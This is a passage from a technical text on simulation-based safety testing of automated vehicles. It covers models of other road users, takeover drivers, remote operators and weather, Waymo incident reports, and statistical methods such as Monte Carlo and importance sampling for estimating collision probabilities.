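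*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) analyses 3,878 cut-ins extracted from recordings made by Waymo's vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 m in front of the Waymo and 9.57 m in front of human drivers, and the difference remained among cases at similar speeds. However, gaps under 5 m were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1%, compared with 14.4%), so a tester could not correct for the difference just by subtracting 2 m from every gap measured in front of human drivers.

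These gaps are shorter than those in the example partly because the search covered only cars within 25 m. Many were fairly harmless because the Waymo was not closing on the other car at that moment in 91.4% of the cut-ins in front of it, whereas the vehicle in the example closes at 10 m/s. If drivers in the example left 2 m less on average, for a mean gap of 23 m, the collision probability would rise from 1.0% to 2.7%.

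Researchers disagree about why drivers behave differently around automated vehicles. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers either exploit the vehicle's caution or have learned that it brakes reliably. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites a finding that drivers behave differently only when they can recognise the vehicle as automated. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites a dissenting view that drivers' reactions depend on trust in the technology, not on how the vehicle drives. If trust matters, drivers' behaviour could change after a widely reported crash even if the software stayed the same.

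### The people involved

Other drivers are only one of the groups whose behaviour a tester has to model, and the system can influence all of them:

| Person | What the tester does not know | How the system can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users | When they will pull in, brake or step into the road | They may take more risks if they expect the vehicle to yield |
| Driver who must take over | How soon they will act, and how well | A longer warning tends to make them respond later |
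| Remote staff | How long they will take to answer, and whether they will be right | Many vehicles asking at once create a queue |
| Passengers | Whether they will open a door or press a stop button | Sudden braking may alarm them |
| Bystanders | Whether they will stay out of the road | A vehicle that slows down may encourage them to cross |

In a simulation, a *reactive* actor changes its behaviour in response to the system under test, while a *non-reactive* actor does the same thing regardless.

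### Replaying recorded traffic

The simplest way to include people in a simulation is *replay*, in which the simulator moves each road user along a recorded path at the recorded times. Their behaviour is realistic as long as the tested vehicle drives as the recording vehicle did, but they cannot respond if it drives differently.

Suppose a recorded car pulled in 25 m ahead of a human driver. If the automated vehicle is 15 m further along the road at that moment than the human driver was, the replayed car pulls in 10 m ahead of it and they collide, whereas a real driver would probably have waited.

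Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four driving systems in *AETHER*, a simulator built from recorded drives. They ran 656 pairs of simulations, with replayed traffic in one run of each pair and reactive traffic in the other. Collisions that were not the tested system's fault, nearly all of them cars running into it from behind under replay, fell from 195 with replayed traffic to 9 with reactive traffic. Collisions that were the system's fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference that could be due to chance. A tester who counted every collision under replay would therefore have blamed the systems for many crashes that the simulation caused.

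Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, replaced the automated vehicle's recorded path with a different but feasible one in 2,636 scenes. Replayed traffic collided with the vehicle in 83% of these scenes. They chose scenes in which the new path would cause a conflict, so this rate is not typical.

Replay still has uses. The four systems in AETHER ranked in the same order with both kinds of traffic, although the differences between adjacent systems were too small to be reliable. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains a driving system on replayed traffic because its reward compares the system with the recorded human driver, and this comparison would not be meaningful if the other cars reacted.

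### Rules with random parameters

A rule-based model calculates what a driver does from the current situation. A common one is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a driver's acceleration as

a·[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

The model's inputs are the driver's speed v, the gap s to the car ahead and the closing speed Δv. The driver wants a speed of v₀ and a gap of s\*, which depends on the distance s₀ kept when stationary and the time gap T kept when moving. The other two parameters are the maximum acceleration a and the comfortable braking rate b.

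Drawing the parameters at random for each driver produces a varied population. At a steady 20 m/s with a minimum gap s₀ = 2 m, a driver with a time headway T = 1.5 s wants a gap of 32 m, while one with T = 0.8 s wants only 18 m.

The basic Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) leaves out lane changes, which need separate rules, and assumes that drivers react instantly and never look away. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* cites research in which the model also failed to capture how people change their driving near automated vehicles. The reactive cars in AETHER use IDM to brake when something blocks their path. Collisions may therefore have fallen from 195 to 9 both because the errors of replay disappeared and because the simulated followers were more attentive than real ones. Li and colleagues have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

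Their pedestrian model is also based on rules. A pedestrian near the kerb steps into the road within a short time Δt with probability

1 − exp(−λ·Δt)

The rate λ at which a pedestrian steps out depends on the gap to the approaching vehicle, whether that vehicle is yielding, how long the pedestrian has waited, whether there is a marked crossing, the distance to the kerb and the walking speed. With λ = 0.5 per second, for example, the pedestrian has a 39% chance of stepping out within one second.

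Li and colleagues fitted the model to recorded crossings and tested it on held-out ones, which it predicted much better than a model with a constant rate. But the recordings contained few cases of vehicles yielding, so Li and colleagues set the effect of yielding by assumption. Simulated pedestrians entered the road earlier in 92% of cases when the vehicle yielded, which partly reflects that assumption. The data is therefore weakest on how people respond to the vehicle, which is what a reactive model is meant to capture.

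### Traffic agents learned from data

Researchers can train a neural network on recorded traffic instead of writing rules for how road users behave. This network, called a *learned traffic agent*, uses a road map and the recent movements of everyone nearby to predict what each road user will do next. Many of these models sample from several possible movements, so repeated runs of the same scene can turn out differently.

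The main realism test is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic. It combines measures of motion (such as speed), interaction (such as collisions) and road use (such as running red lights) into a score from 0 to 1. On the 2025 version, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists scores of 0.7855 for the model SMART-R1 and 0.7200 for the model VBD. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that the rule-based simulator SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 version, and notes that SUMO needs less computation and is easier to interpret. The organisers revise the measures every year, so scores from different years are only roughly comparable.

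The score covers only selected road users, mostly those with long recorded tracks. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore also counts collisions and other abnormal events among all moving road users.

A more serious limitation is that the traffic model also controls the automated vehicle in this test, so it can coordinate everyone's movements. In ReactSim-Bench, Zhang and colleagues let the automated vehicle drive independently instead, and counted the collisions that other vehicles caused with it:

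| Traffic model | Average distance from recorded positions | Collisions per scene when the model controls every vehicle | Collisions per scene when the automated vehicle is independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.01 | 0.14 |

MTR, CTG and SMART all did better than replay, which caused 0.98 collisions per scene. MTR reacted much better than CTG despite matching the recordings less closely, and SMART caused eleven times as many collisions when it no longer controlled the automated vehicle. These scenes are harder than ordinary traffic, but a tester measuring a 1% collision probability cannot ignore simulated traffic that causes crashes this often. Learned agents are trained mostly on ordinary driving, so they have little basis for predicting how people respond to a vehicle that behaves unusually.

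### Drivers who must take over

Some systems drive by themselves but can ask a person in the vehicle to take control. *Takeover time* is the interval between this request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites a meta-analysis in which the average takeover time was 2.72 s and study averages ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s. Data from four manufacturers' real vehicles gave 1.14 s, so simulator results may not carry over to the road.

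Takeover time depends on the driver's age and activity, the traffic and the warning signal. It also depends on how much time the system allows, since drivers with more time tend to respond later. A tester therefore cannot measure takeover time with a ten-second warning and reuse the result for a five-second one.

The distribution of takeover times has a long tail of slow responses. If the mean is 2.7 s and the standard deviation is 1.4 s, 0.9% of drivers would need more than 6 s under a normal distribution, compared with 3.0% under a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed data.

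In the cut-in scenario, a driver who needed 2.72 s would require a gap of 35.5 m. The gap is shorter than that in 98% of cut-ins, so the vehicle has to handle the cut-in itself.

With *Level 2* systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises, drivers may take over without a request from the system. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reviews 6,206 takeovers on real roads. In 65.6% of the takeovers where drivers braked or steered, they began doing so before the system switched off. In 2,031 cases the vehicle was still closing on the car ahead when the system switched off, and in 78.5% of these the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before. A simulation that stopped when the system switched off would miss the most dangerous moment in most of these cases.

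To model the braking that follows, Wang and Zhou used *looming*, the closing speed divided by the remaining distance. In the cut-in, looming is 0.4 per second at 25 m and 0.8 at 12.5 m. Their model also brakes harder at higher speeds and shorter gaps. They tested it on drivers whose data they had not used for fitting. Over five seconds, its typical error in the distance to the car ahead was 1.34 m when given that car's real movements and 1.84 m when it predicted them.

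The model leaves out drivers who never respond, because the data contains only takeovers that happened. It can therefore be used to describe how people brake, but not to estimate how often they fail to brake.

### Remote staff

Most driverless cars can ask remote staff for advice. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 such agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis. A tester needs to model how long an agent takes to answer and how often the answer is wrong.

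Public data does not show how long remote staff take to respond or how often they intervene. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of 150 ms to its American centres and 250 ms to those abroad, but this covers only the connection, not the time a person takes to respond. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave no figure when a US senator asked how long staff take to respond. It replied that if nobody answered, a truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that none of the seven companies he questioned would disclose how often staff intervene.

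Response time also depends on how many vehicles need help. If a power cut disabled traffic lights and 700 cars requested help at once, 70 agents taking 30 s per request would leave the last cars waiting four and a half minutes. An average measured on a normal day would underestimate this delay.

Remote agents can also give a vehicle wrong answers. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary report by American accident investigators, describes how a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children on 12 January 2026 and asked whether the bus had "active signals". The agent answered "No" and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Companies had assured a senator that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice, but this car acted on a wrong answer, so a model also has to include the chance of that happening.

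Remote operators outside road traffic also adapt to the system. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) tested people driving a mobile robot remotely at six levels of delay. They slowed down significantly to keep control once the delay rose from 200 ms to 300 ms, and their accuracy also fell. A simulation that added the delay but kept the operator's speed constant would overestimate the errors and miss the slowdown.

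### Whether reckless behaviour has a probability

The drivers in the cut-in have all been attentive so far. Suppose that 95% leave gaps averaging 25 m, while 5% are inattentive and leave gaps averaging 12 m, with a standard deviation of 5 m in both groups. About 1.0% of the first group's cut-ins and 60.5% of the second group's end in a collision:

0.95 × 1.0% + 0.05 × 60.5% ≈ 4.0%

The inattentive drivers cause about three quarters of the collisions. Each percentage point added to their share of drivers raises the collision probability by about 0.6 percentage points, so the estimate depends heavily on that share, which is hard to measure. A sample of fifty recorded cut-ins would have an 8% chance of including no inattentive drivers. Even with plenty of data, fitting a single bell curve to attentive and inattentive drivers together would give a collision probability of 2.8% instead of 4.0%.

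The argument for assigning a probability to rule-breaking is that it happens often enough to measure. In the Austin incident, five human drivers also passed the stopped bus. Cameras on such buses record this, so a school district could calculate how many drivers pass per stop. Leaving a behaviour out of the model, as the 1.0% estimate did, in effect gives it a probability of zero.

The case against predicting human behaviour from past frequencies starts from a distinction in economics between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. *Navigating uncertainty* (Cooke, Lingam and colleagues, 2026) points out that in real traffic people estimate and learn these probabilities and influence one another. Alhuraish and colleagues cite a game-theoretic argument that a vehicle that always yields gives everyone around it a reason to take the gap. Past frequencies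 would then be a poor guide to future behaviour. If the share of drivers who leave very short gaps grew from 5% to 15% as people got used to automated vehicles, the collision probability would rise to 9.9%.

This objection is much stronger for deliberate behaviour than for inattention. People look at their phones whether or not the car behind them is automated, so a tester can estimate how often this happens, at least as a range. If 2% to 10% of drivers are inattentive, the collision probability lies between 2.2% and 6.9%. A driver who cuts in to watch an automated vehicle brake is more like an attacker who jams a radio link. The tester has no stable frequency for such behaviour until the vehicles are on the road and someone can count the cut-ins.

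## Uncertainty in the physical environment

Weather and road conditions, unlike other drivers, do not react to the automated vehicle, so records of them stay valid after a software update. These records can still be misleading if the vehicle will operate in a different place or season, or if an important condition never occurred during recording.

### Grip

A vehicle on a level road can brake at no more than about μ·g, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is 9.8 m/s². Dry asphalt typically has a μ of 0.7 or more, wet asphalt 0.4 to 0.6, and snow and ice 0.1 to 0.3. Suppose the road in the cut-in is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². It then needs a gap of 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 m, and 6.7% of cut-ins end in a collision. If the road is wet 20% of the time, the average is

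0.8 × 1.0% + 0.2 × 6.7% = 2.1%

The average does not show that 63% of the collisions happen on wet roads, where the obvious remedy is to slow down. If the vehicle closed on the other car at 8 m/s in the wet, it would need a gap of only 12 m. The wet-road figure would fall to 0.5% and the average to 0.9%. Both calculations assume that drivers leave the same gaps in the rain as on dry roads, which a tester would have to check.

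The 6.7% is also calculated as if all wet roads were alike. If half of them allow braking at 3 m/s² and half at 5 m/s², the average is still 4 m/s², but the collision probability on wet roads is 13.8%. Khan and colleagues give the friction coefficient as an example of a parameter that engineers know only approximately, and note that developers of automated vehicles may use idealised friction values early on. In this example, using an idealised value would roughly halve the estimated collision probability.

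Slope matters too, because gravity works against the brakes on the way down. A 5% gradient costs about 0.5 m/s² of braking:

| Surface | Collisions on a level road | Collisions on a 5% downhill slope |
|---|---|---|
| Dry (6 m/s²) | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Wet (4 m/s²) | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| Icy (2 m/s²) | 84% | 99.6% |

The slope adds six percentage points on wet roads but has little effect on dry roads. Testers who varied the slope only on dry roads would miss this, so they have to vary environmental conditions together.

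*Latin hypercube sampling* covers the range of each environmental variable without running a full grid of combinations. It divides each variable's distribution into as many equally likely slices as there are runs and samples each slice once. It can still miss combinations of conditions. If 20% of roads are wet and 5% are steep, a sample of 100 runs contains exactly 20 wet roads and 5 steep ones, but in about a third of such samples no road is both.

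### Which conditions have a distribution

Grip is easy to describe with numbers, at least in principle. Other environmental conditions differ in how much a tester can say about them:

| Condition | How a scenario can describe it | Where its frequency comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, fog, temperature | Distribution | Weather stations |
| Light | Calculated height of the sun, with a distribution for cloud | Calendar and weather stations |
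| Grip | A distribution for each state of the surface | Friction measurements and weather records |
| Wind | Distributions for average speed and gusts | Weather stations, or sensors at flying height |
| Gradient and road layout | Fixed values from a map | The map, weighted by the distance driven on each road |
| Construction closures | List of layouts | Notices of planned work |
| Objects on the road | List of types, or a distribution of sizes | Reports of debris, which are incomplete |

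Light is the most predictable part of the physical environment because only cloud cover is random. The date, time and place determine the sun's position, so a tester can calculate exactly when a road points into a low sun that could blind a camera.

Testers cannot list every unexpected object that might be on the road, such as something that fell off a truck, but they can put distributions on the properties that determine whether a vehicle can safely drive over an object, such as its height and hardness. Road grip also affects whether the vehicle can stop in time. At 30 m/s, an example vehicle needs 90 m to stop for a stationary object on a dry road and 128 m on a wet one.

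Some environmental conditions have not been identified by anyone. ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies, allows for them by classifying scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance*, explain that verification focuses on the known unsafe scenarios and validation on the unknown unsafe ones.

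### From the ODD to a test parameter

A manufacturer might state in its ODD that the vehicle drives on motorways, by day and night, in rain but not on snow or ice. The tester turns each phrase into a variable. The surface is dry or wet, the sun can be at any height, and the gradient comes from the map. The tester must also decide how often each value occurs and link variables that depend on each other, for example by making braking weaker on a wet surface.

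Hodge and colleagues warn that the operating environment may be underspecified at design time, or even unknown. The term "rain" is underspecified because it covers both drizzle and a cloudburst that floods the road.

Excluding a condition from the ODD reduces the risk only if something keeps the vehicle away from that condition. Suppose the road is icy 0.5% of the time. Since 84% of cut-ins on ice end in a collision, ice would add about 0.4 percentage points to the collision probability. If forecasts and road sensors keep the vehicle off nine out of ten icy roads, about 0.04 points remain. A tester who deletes ice from the scenarios because it lies outside the ODD leaves this remaining risk out of the estimate.

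Waymo narrowed its ODD in this way after a flood. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes how an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from more of the times and places where they might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. This did not keep every car out of floodwater. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that Waymo later paused its service in Atlanta after flash floods left one car needing recovery and held up a handful of others.

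### Frequencies from weather records

Estimates of how often roads are wet, such as the 20% above, usually start from the hourly record of a nearby weather station. The station records rain, but a road stays wet after the rain stops. If it rains 10% of the time and the road is wet 20% of the time, a tester who uses the rain figure gets a collision probability of 1.6% instead of 2.1%.

The share of cut-ins that happen on wet roads can also differ from the share of hours that are wet. Suppose rain tends to fall in the rush hour, so that a wet hour has twice as many cut-ins as a dry one. A third of all cut-ins then happen on wet roads, and the collision probability is 2.9%.

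Records from the wrong place or season cause larger errors. In a dry summer, when the road is wet 5% of the time, 1.3% of cut-ins end in a collision, compared with 3.8% in a winter when the road is wet half the time. A manufacturer that gathered data in the summer and launched in the winter would underestimate the collision probability by a factor of about three.

There is a simple correction if the tester has kept the results for wet and dry roads apart, because the two figures can be combined again with the new frequencies. It has two limits:

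- The wet-road figure itself may not carry over. Another city may have steeper roads or smoother asphalt, so that the vehicle brakes less well in the same rain.
- The correction cannot supply a condition that never appeared in the data. If a manufacturer has tested only in a warm city, it has no collision figure for ice to combine with anything.

A long weather record can contain less information than its size suggests. A year has 8,760 hourly readings, but rain comes in spells, so neighbouring readings are often similar, and the year contains only one winter.

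### Wind and terrain

Wind matters as much for a drone as grip does for a car. Its force grows with the square of its speed, so average speeds are misleading. If the wind blows at 2 m/s half the time and at 10 m/s the other half, its average speed is 6 m/s, but a simulation with a steady wind at that speed would push the drone with only 36% of the force of the 10 m/s wind.

A wind model also has to specify how long gusts last. The common *Dryden model* treats turbulence as a random signal with a strength and a typical length. A drone flying at 10 m/s crosses a 50 m gust in about 5 s, long enough for the gust to push it well off course. If the simulator instead drew an independent wind speed at every time step, the pushes would largely cancel out.

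How far a gust moves the drone also depends on the drone itself. Khan and colleagues describe a quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) set to hold a height of 10 m. Its pressure sensor readings fluctuate, gusts push it up or down, and the controller adjusts the throttle to bring it back. If the controller reacts too strongly or too weakly, the drone oscillates around 10 m. The height error for a given gust is therefore a system quantity, like a camera's miss rate in rain, and retuning the controller changes it.

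Weather stations normally measure wind 10 m above open ground, but a delivery drone may fly between buildings that block the wind in one street and funnel it through the next. Khan and colleagues note that designers may assume "standard day" conditions, which means 15 °C at sea level. At 35 °C the air is about 6% less dense, so the rotors produce about 6% less lift at the same speed.

Uneven terrain disturbs wheeled robots in a similar way. Khan and colleagues point out that it can introduce effects missing from the controller's model, and a tester cannot find these effects by varying that model's parameters.

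### Construction closures

Temporary roadworks can make an accurate road map out of date. In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all Californian freeways from 11 November. The DMV also cited an incident on another freeway, where a car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. The closure incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

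Waymo already knew about this kind of hazard. In May, the company said its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business. The cars had driven on Californian freeways for years before carrying the public there, and Paoletto describes closed-course trials and phased road testing as part of how the company expands.

Its cars had also entered closures before. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 entries in the spring. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs that closed a ramp. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. According to the report, the May entries may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

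The second cause would be hard to find by testing closures one at a time. ISO 21448 calls the set of circumstances that exposes a weakness a *triggering condition*. Hodge and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that is dangerous only when other obstacles stand in particular places. A simulation with cones on an otherwise empty freeway would not have put the two priorities in conflict.

In June, Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when a car may be in one. It also improved its handling of planned closures. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports from the next recall notice that eight more incidents still occurred between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed the software again on 6 November, but three more cars entered a closure on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important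 Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). That recall covered all 4,488 cars in the fleet. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

If the cars still passed 10,000 construction zones a day, they passed about 400,000 in the forty days from 1 October to 9 November, so the 11 incidents imply a failure rate of roughly one in 36,000. But the 10,000 includes zones on city streets, and all 11 incidents happened on freeways, so the rate for freeway closures must be higher. The overall rate does not show this difference, just as the 2.1% does not show the wet-road figure.

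The incidents were not independent either. The 13 spring entries happened on only three days, probably because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. With 13 independent events, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number would be about 7 to 22, so its upper end would be three times its lower end. With three independent events, the interval would be 0.6 to 9, a ratio of 14.

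Testers can therefore estimate how often closures occur, at least for planned work, but they have no distribution over the forms a closure can take. The practical approach is to keep a list of known forms and extend it after each incident, with entries such as a ramp closed only by signs, a gap between cones, or a hazard in the next lane that makes the closed one look safer. The second November recall adds another entry. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. A test of that situation needs an instruction that still applies when the sensors can no longer detect the officer who gave it.

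Before freeway trips can resume in California, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their ODD, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

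## From uncertain scenarios to a risk estimate with error bounds

The collision probabilities for the cut-in have so far come from a formula, mostly with one source of uncertainty changing at a time. On the road, other drivers, the weather, the radio link and the vehicle's own delays all vary at once, and no formula gives the collision probability in a realistic simulator. The tester has to estimate it from thousands of simulated runs, each ending with or without a collision, and then work out how far the estimate could be from the true value.

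### Plain Monte Carlo

In *Monte Carlo* simulation, the tester draws a value for every uncertain parameter from its distribution, runs the resulting concrete scenario, and repeats. Let R(x) be 1 if scenario x ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. After N runs, the estimated collision probability is the share of runs that collided:

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ R(xₖ)

Chance makes this estimate miss the true probability p by a typical amount, the *standard error*, of

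√(p(1 − p) / N)

For the cut-in, p is 1.0%, so 1,000 runs produce about ten collisions and a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points.

The method is slow for rare collisions because a run without a collision adds almost no information. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of p takes about 100 collisions, and therefore about 100/p runs. That means 10,000 runs for a collision probability of 1%, but 100 million for one in a million. At a minute and a half per run, as in Ito and Azumi's tests, 100 million runs would take one computer about 285 years.

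### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* simulates dangerous cases more often than they occur and then reweights the results to remove the bias. Let f be the distribution of scenarios in traffic and q the distribution from which the tester draws. The estimate becomes

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ R(xₖ) · f(xₖ) / q(xₖ)

The weight f/q corrects for how much more often the tester draws a scenario than traffic produces it. For the cut-in, the tester could keep the standard deviation of 5 m but move the mean gap from 25 m to the critical 13.3 m. Half of the runs then end in a collision. A collision with a 12 m gap gets a weight of 0.035 and one with a 10 m gap a weight of 0.014, because traffic produces these gaps far less often than the tester draws them. After 1,000 runs, the standard error is 0.05 percentage points. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 38,000 runs for the same standard error.

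Importance sampling saves more runs as collisions become rarer. If the collision probability p were one in a million, it would need about 540 runs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of p, while plain Monte Carlo would need 100 million. The figure of 540 assumes an ideal case, with one parameter and a known critical value. Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, cite a study in which importance sampling matched plain Monte Carlo with a thousandth of the runs.

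The method can also miss failures without any sign of trouble. Suppose a software fault makes the vehicle ignore cars that pull in more than 40 m ahead. Such gaps make up 0.13% of cut-ins, so the true collision probability is 1.1%. The shifted distribution almost never draws a gap that long, so the tester would still get 1.0% and a small standard error. Drawing some of the runs from f guards against this.

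Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use importance sampling in simulated traffic, where the surrounding vehicles choose an action at every time step. Suppose a driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting in at a given moment and the simulator raises this to 1 in 10. A run with that cut-in is then weighted by 0.01 in the crash-rate estimate. The estimate is unbiased, and the tester doesn't need to describe each dangerous situation beforehand, so the runs can reveal failures that nobody had listed.

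### Searching for failures and estimating their rate

Many tools search for dangerous cases without keeping such weights. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes one such search on driving scenarios written in Scenic. The search learns from earlier runs where failures are likely and draws more samples there. In one test, it found a case in which the vehicle came within 5 m of all five other cars at a junction, measured between their centres. A developer can use this case to fix the problem.

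As with other searches, the share of runs that end in failure is not the failure rate in traffic. If gaps on the road averaged 45 m instead of 25 m, fewer than one cut-in in a billion would end in a collision, but a search would still find the collisions at gaps below 13.3 m. Viswanadha and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for the chance of a failure, but only for a sampling method that spreads its runs evenly over the tester's parameter ranges, so the intervals do not apply to traffic.

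In a proposition published with his dissertation, *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios*, de Gelder (2022) calls searching for failures "not effective for proving that the ADS [automated driving system] is safe". A search that finds no failures doesn't prove safety, since it may have missed the scenarios in which the system fails. Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos (2023), in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, add that testers cannot know in advance which situations are critical, because a situation that is routine for one system may be dangerous for another.

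Searching is not always the better way to find faults either. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares it with drawing tests at random from the distribution of scenarios in operation. Suppose a tester has 1,000 runs for 20 logical scenarios, and a fault affects 1% of the cases in one of them. Giving each scenario 50 runs finds the fault with a probability of 39%. Random draws find it with a probability of 10% if that scenario makes up 1% of traffic, and 95% if it makes up 30%.

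Random draws tend to find the faults that cause most of the harm. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of those faults would hardly reduce the risk.

Tests organised by scenario can still yield a rate if the tester keeps track of frequencies. If θᵢ is the failure probability within logical scenario i, and that scenario makes up a share wᵢ of operation, the overall probability is

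θ = Σ wᵢ · θᵢ

### Sampling the sources together

The distribution f has to cover all sources of uncertainty at once, including how they depend on each other. Suppose that the road in the cut-in is wet 20% of the time, which limits braking to 4 m/s², and that the vehicle takes 1.0 s to react 10% of the time. The result depends on when the slow reactions happen:

| Road and reaction | Cut-ins that end in a collision | Share of cut-ins if rain and slow reactions are independent | Share of cut-ins if slow reactions occur only in rain |
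|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 0.5 s | 1.0% | 72% | 80% |
| Dry, 1.0 s | 9.1% | 8% | 0% |
| Wet, 0.5 s | 6.7% | 18% | 10% |
| Wet, 1.0 s | 30.9% | 2% | 10% |
| **Collisions overall** | | **3.3%** | **4.5%** |

Separate records of weather and reaction times would look the same in both cases. If slow reactions occurred only on dry roads, the collision probability would be 2.9%. A tester who knows how often it rains and how often reactions are slow, but not how the two are related, can therefore say only that the collision probability is between 2.9% and 4.5%. Slow reactions in rain are plausible because rain can delay camera detection.

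Testing each source of uncertainty separately and adding up the effects gives the wrong answer even if the sources are independent. Rain alone adds 1.1 percentage points to the original 1.0% and slow reactions alone add 0.8, for a total of 2.9%, but the figure with both is 3.3%. The other 0.4 points come from cut-ins in which the vehicle both reacts late and brakes weakly.

The parameters of real cut-ins are also dependent. Op den Camp and colleagues describe 6,316 cut-ins from more than 110,000 km of motorway driving in Europe. When drivers pulled in close ahead, they tended to change lanes more slowly, and the gap tended to close more slowly. As in the earlier example of dense and light traffic, drawing gap and speed independently would overestimate collisions.

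No recording covers every combination of conditions, so testers have to choose which dependences to model.

### Input uncertainty

More runs reduce the standard error of a Monte Carlo estimate but do not correct errors in f. If the tester fitted the distribution of gaps to fifty recorded cut-ins, both the mean and the standard deviation are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the collision probability runs from about 0.2% to 3.6%. A million runs with the fitted distribution would give an estimate of 1.0% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, which greatly understates the uncertainty because it leaves out the error in the fit.

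Huang and colleagues call the part that comes from the data *input uncertainty*. The total variance of the estimate p̂ splits into two terms:

Var(p̂) = Var(E[p̂ | θ̂]) + E[Var(p̂ | θ̂)]

Here θ̂ stands for the parameters the tester fitted to the data, such as the mean gap and its standard deviation. The term Var(E[p̂ | θ̂]) is the input uncertainty, and E[Var(p̂ | θ̂)] is the uncertainty from the limited number of runs.

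Huang and colleagues tested what happens when testers ignore input uncertainty by estimating the chance that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by five standard deviations. They knew the right answer, so they could check how often a 95% confidence interval contained it. Intervals based only on simulation error contained it 1.8% of the time with 100 data points and 19% of the time with 10,000. Intervals that included the input uncertainty contained it about 94% to 95% of the time. The test was favourable because the fitted distribution had the right shape.

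### A risk estimate from 63 hours of driving

de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, calculated both parts for three scenario categories. Both work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They built on de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, which had estimated the risk without this error calculation. The risk of a category is

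risk = exposure × collision probability

Twenty experienced drivers each drove the same 50 km route six times in one instrumented car, on urban roads, rural roads and motorways. The 63 hours of data contained 1,300 cases of a leading vehicle slowing down, 297 cut-ins and 291 cases of the car approaching a slower vehicle. The system under test was a simple adaptive cruise control that could brake at up to 6 m/s².

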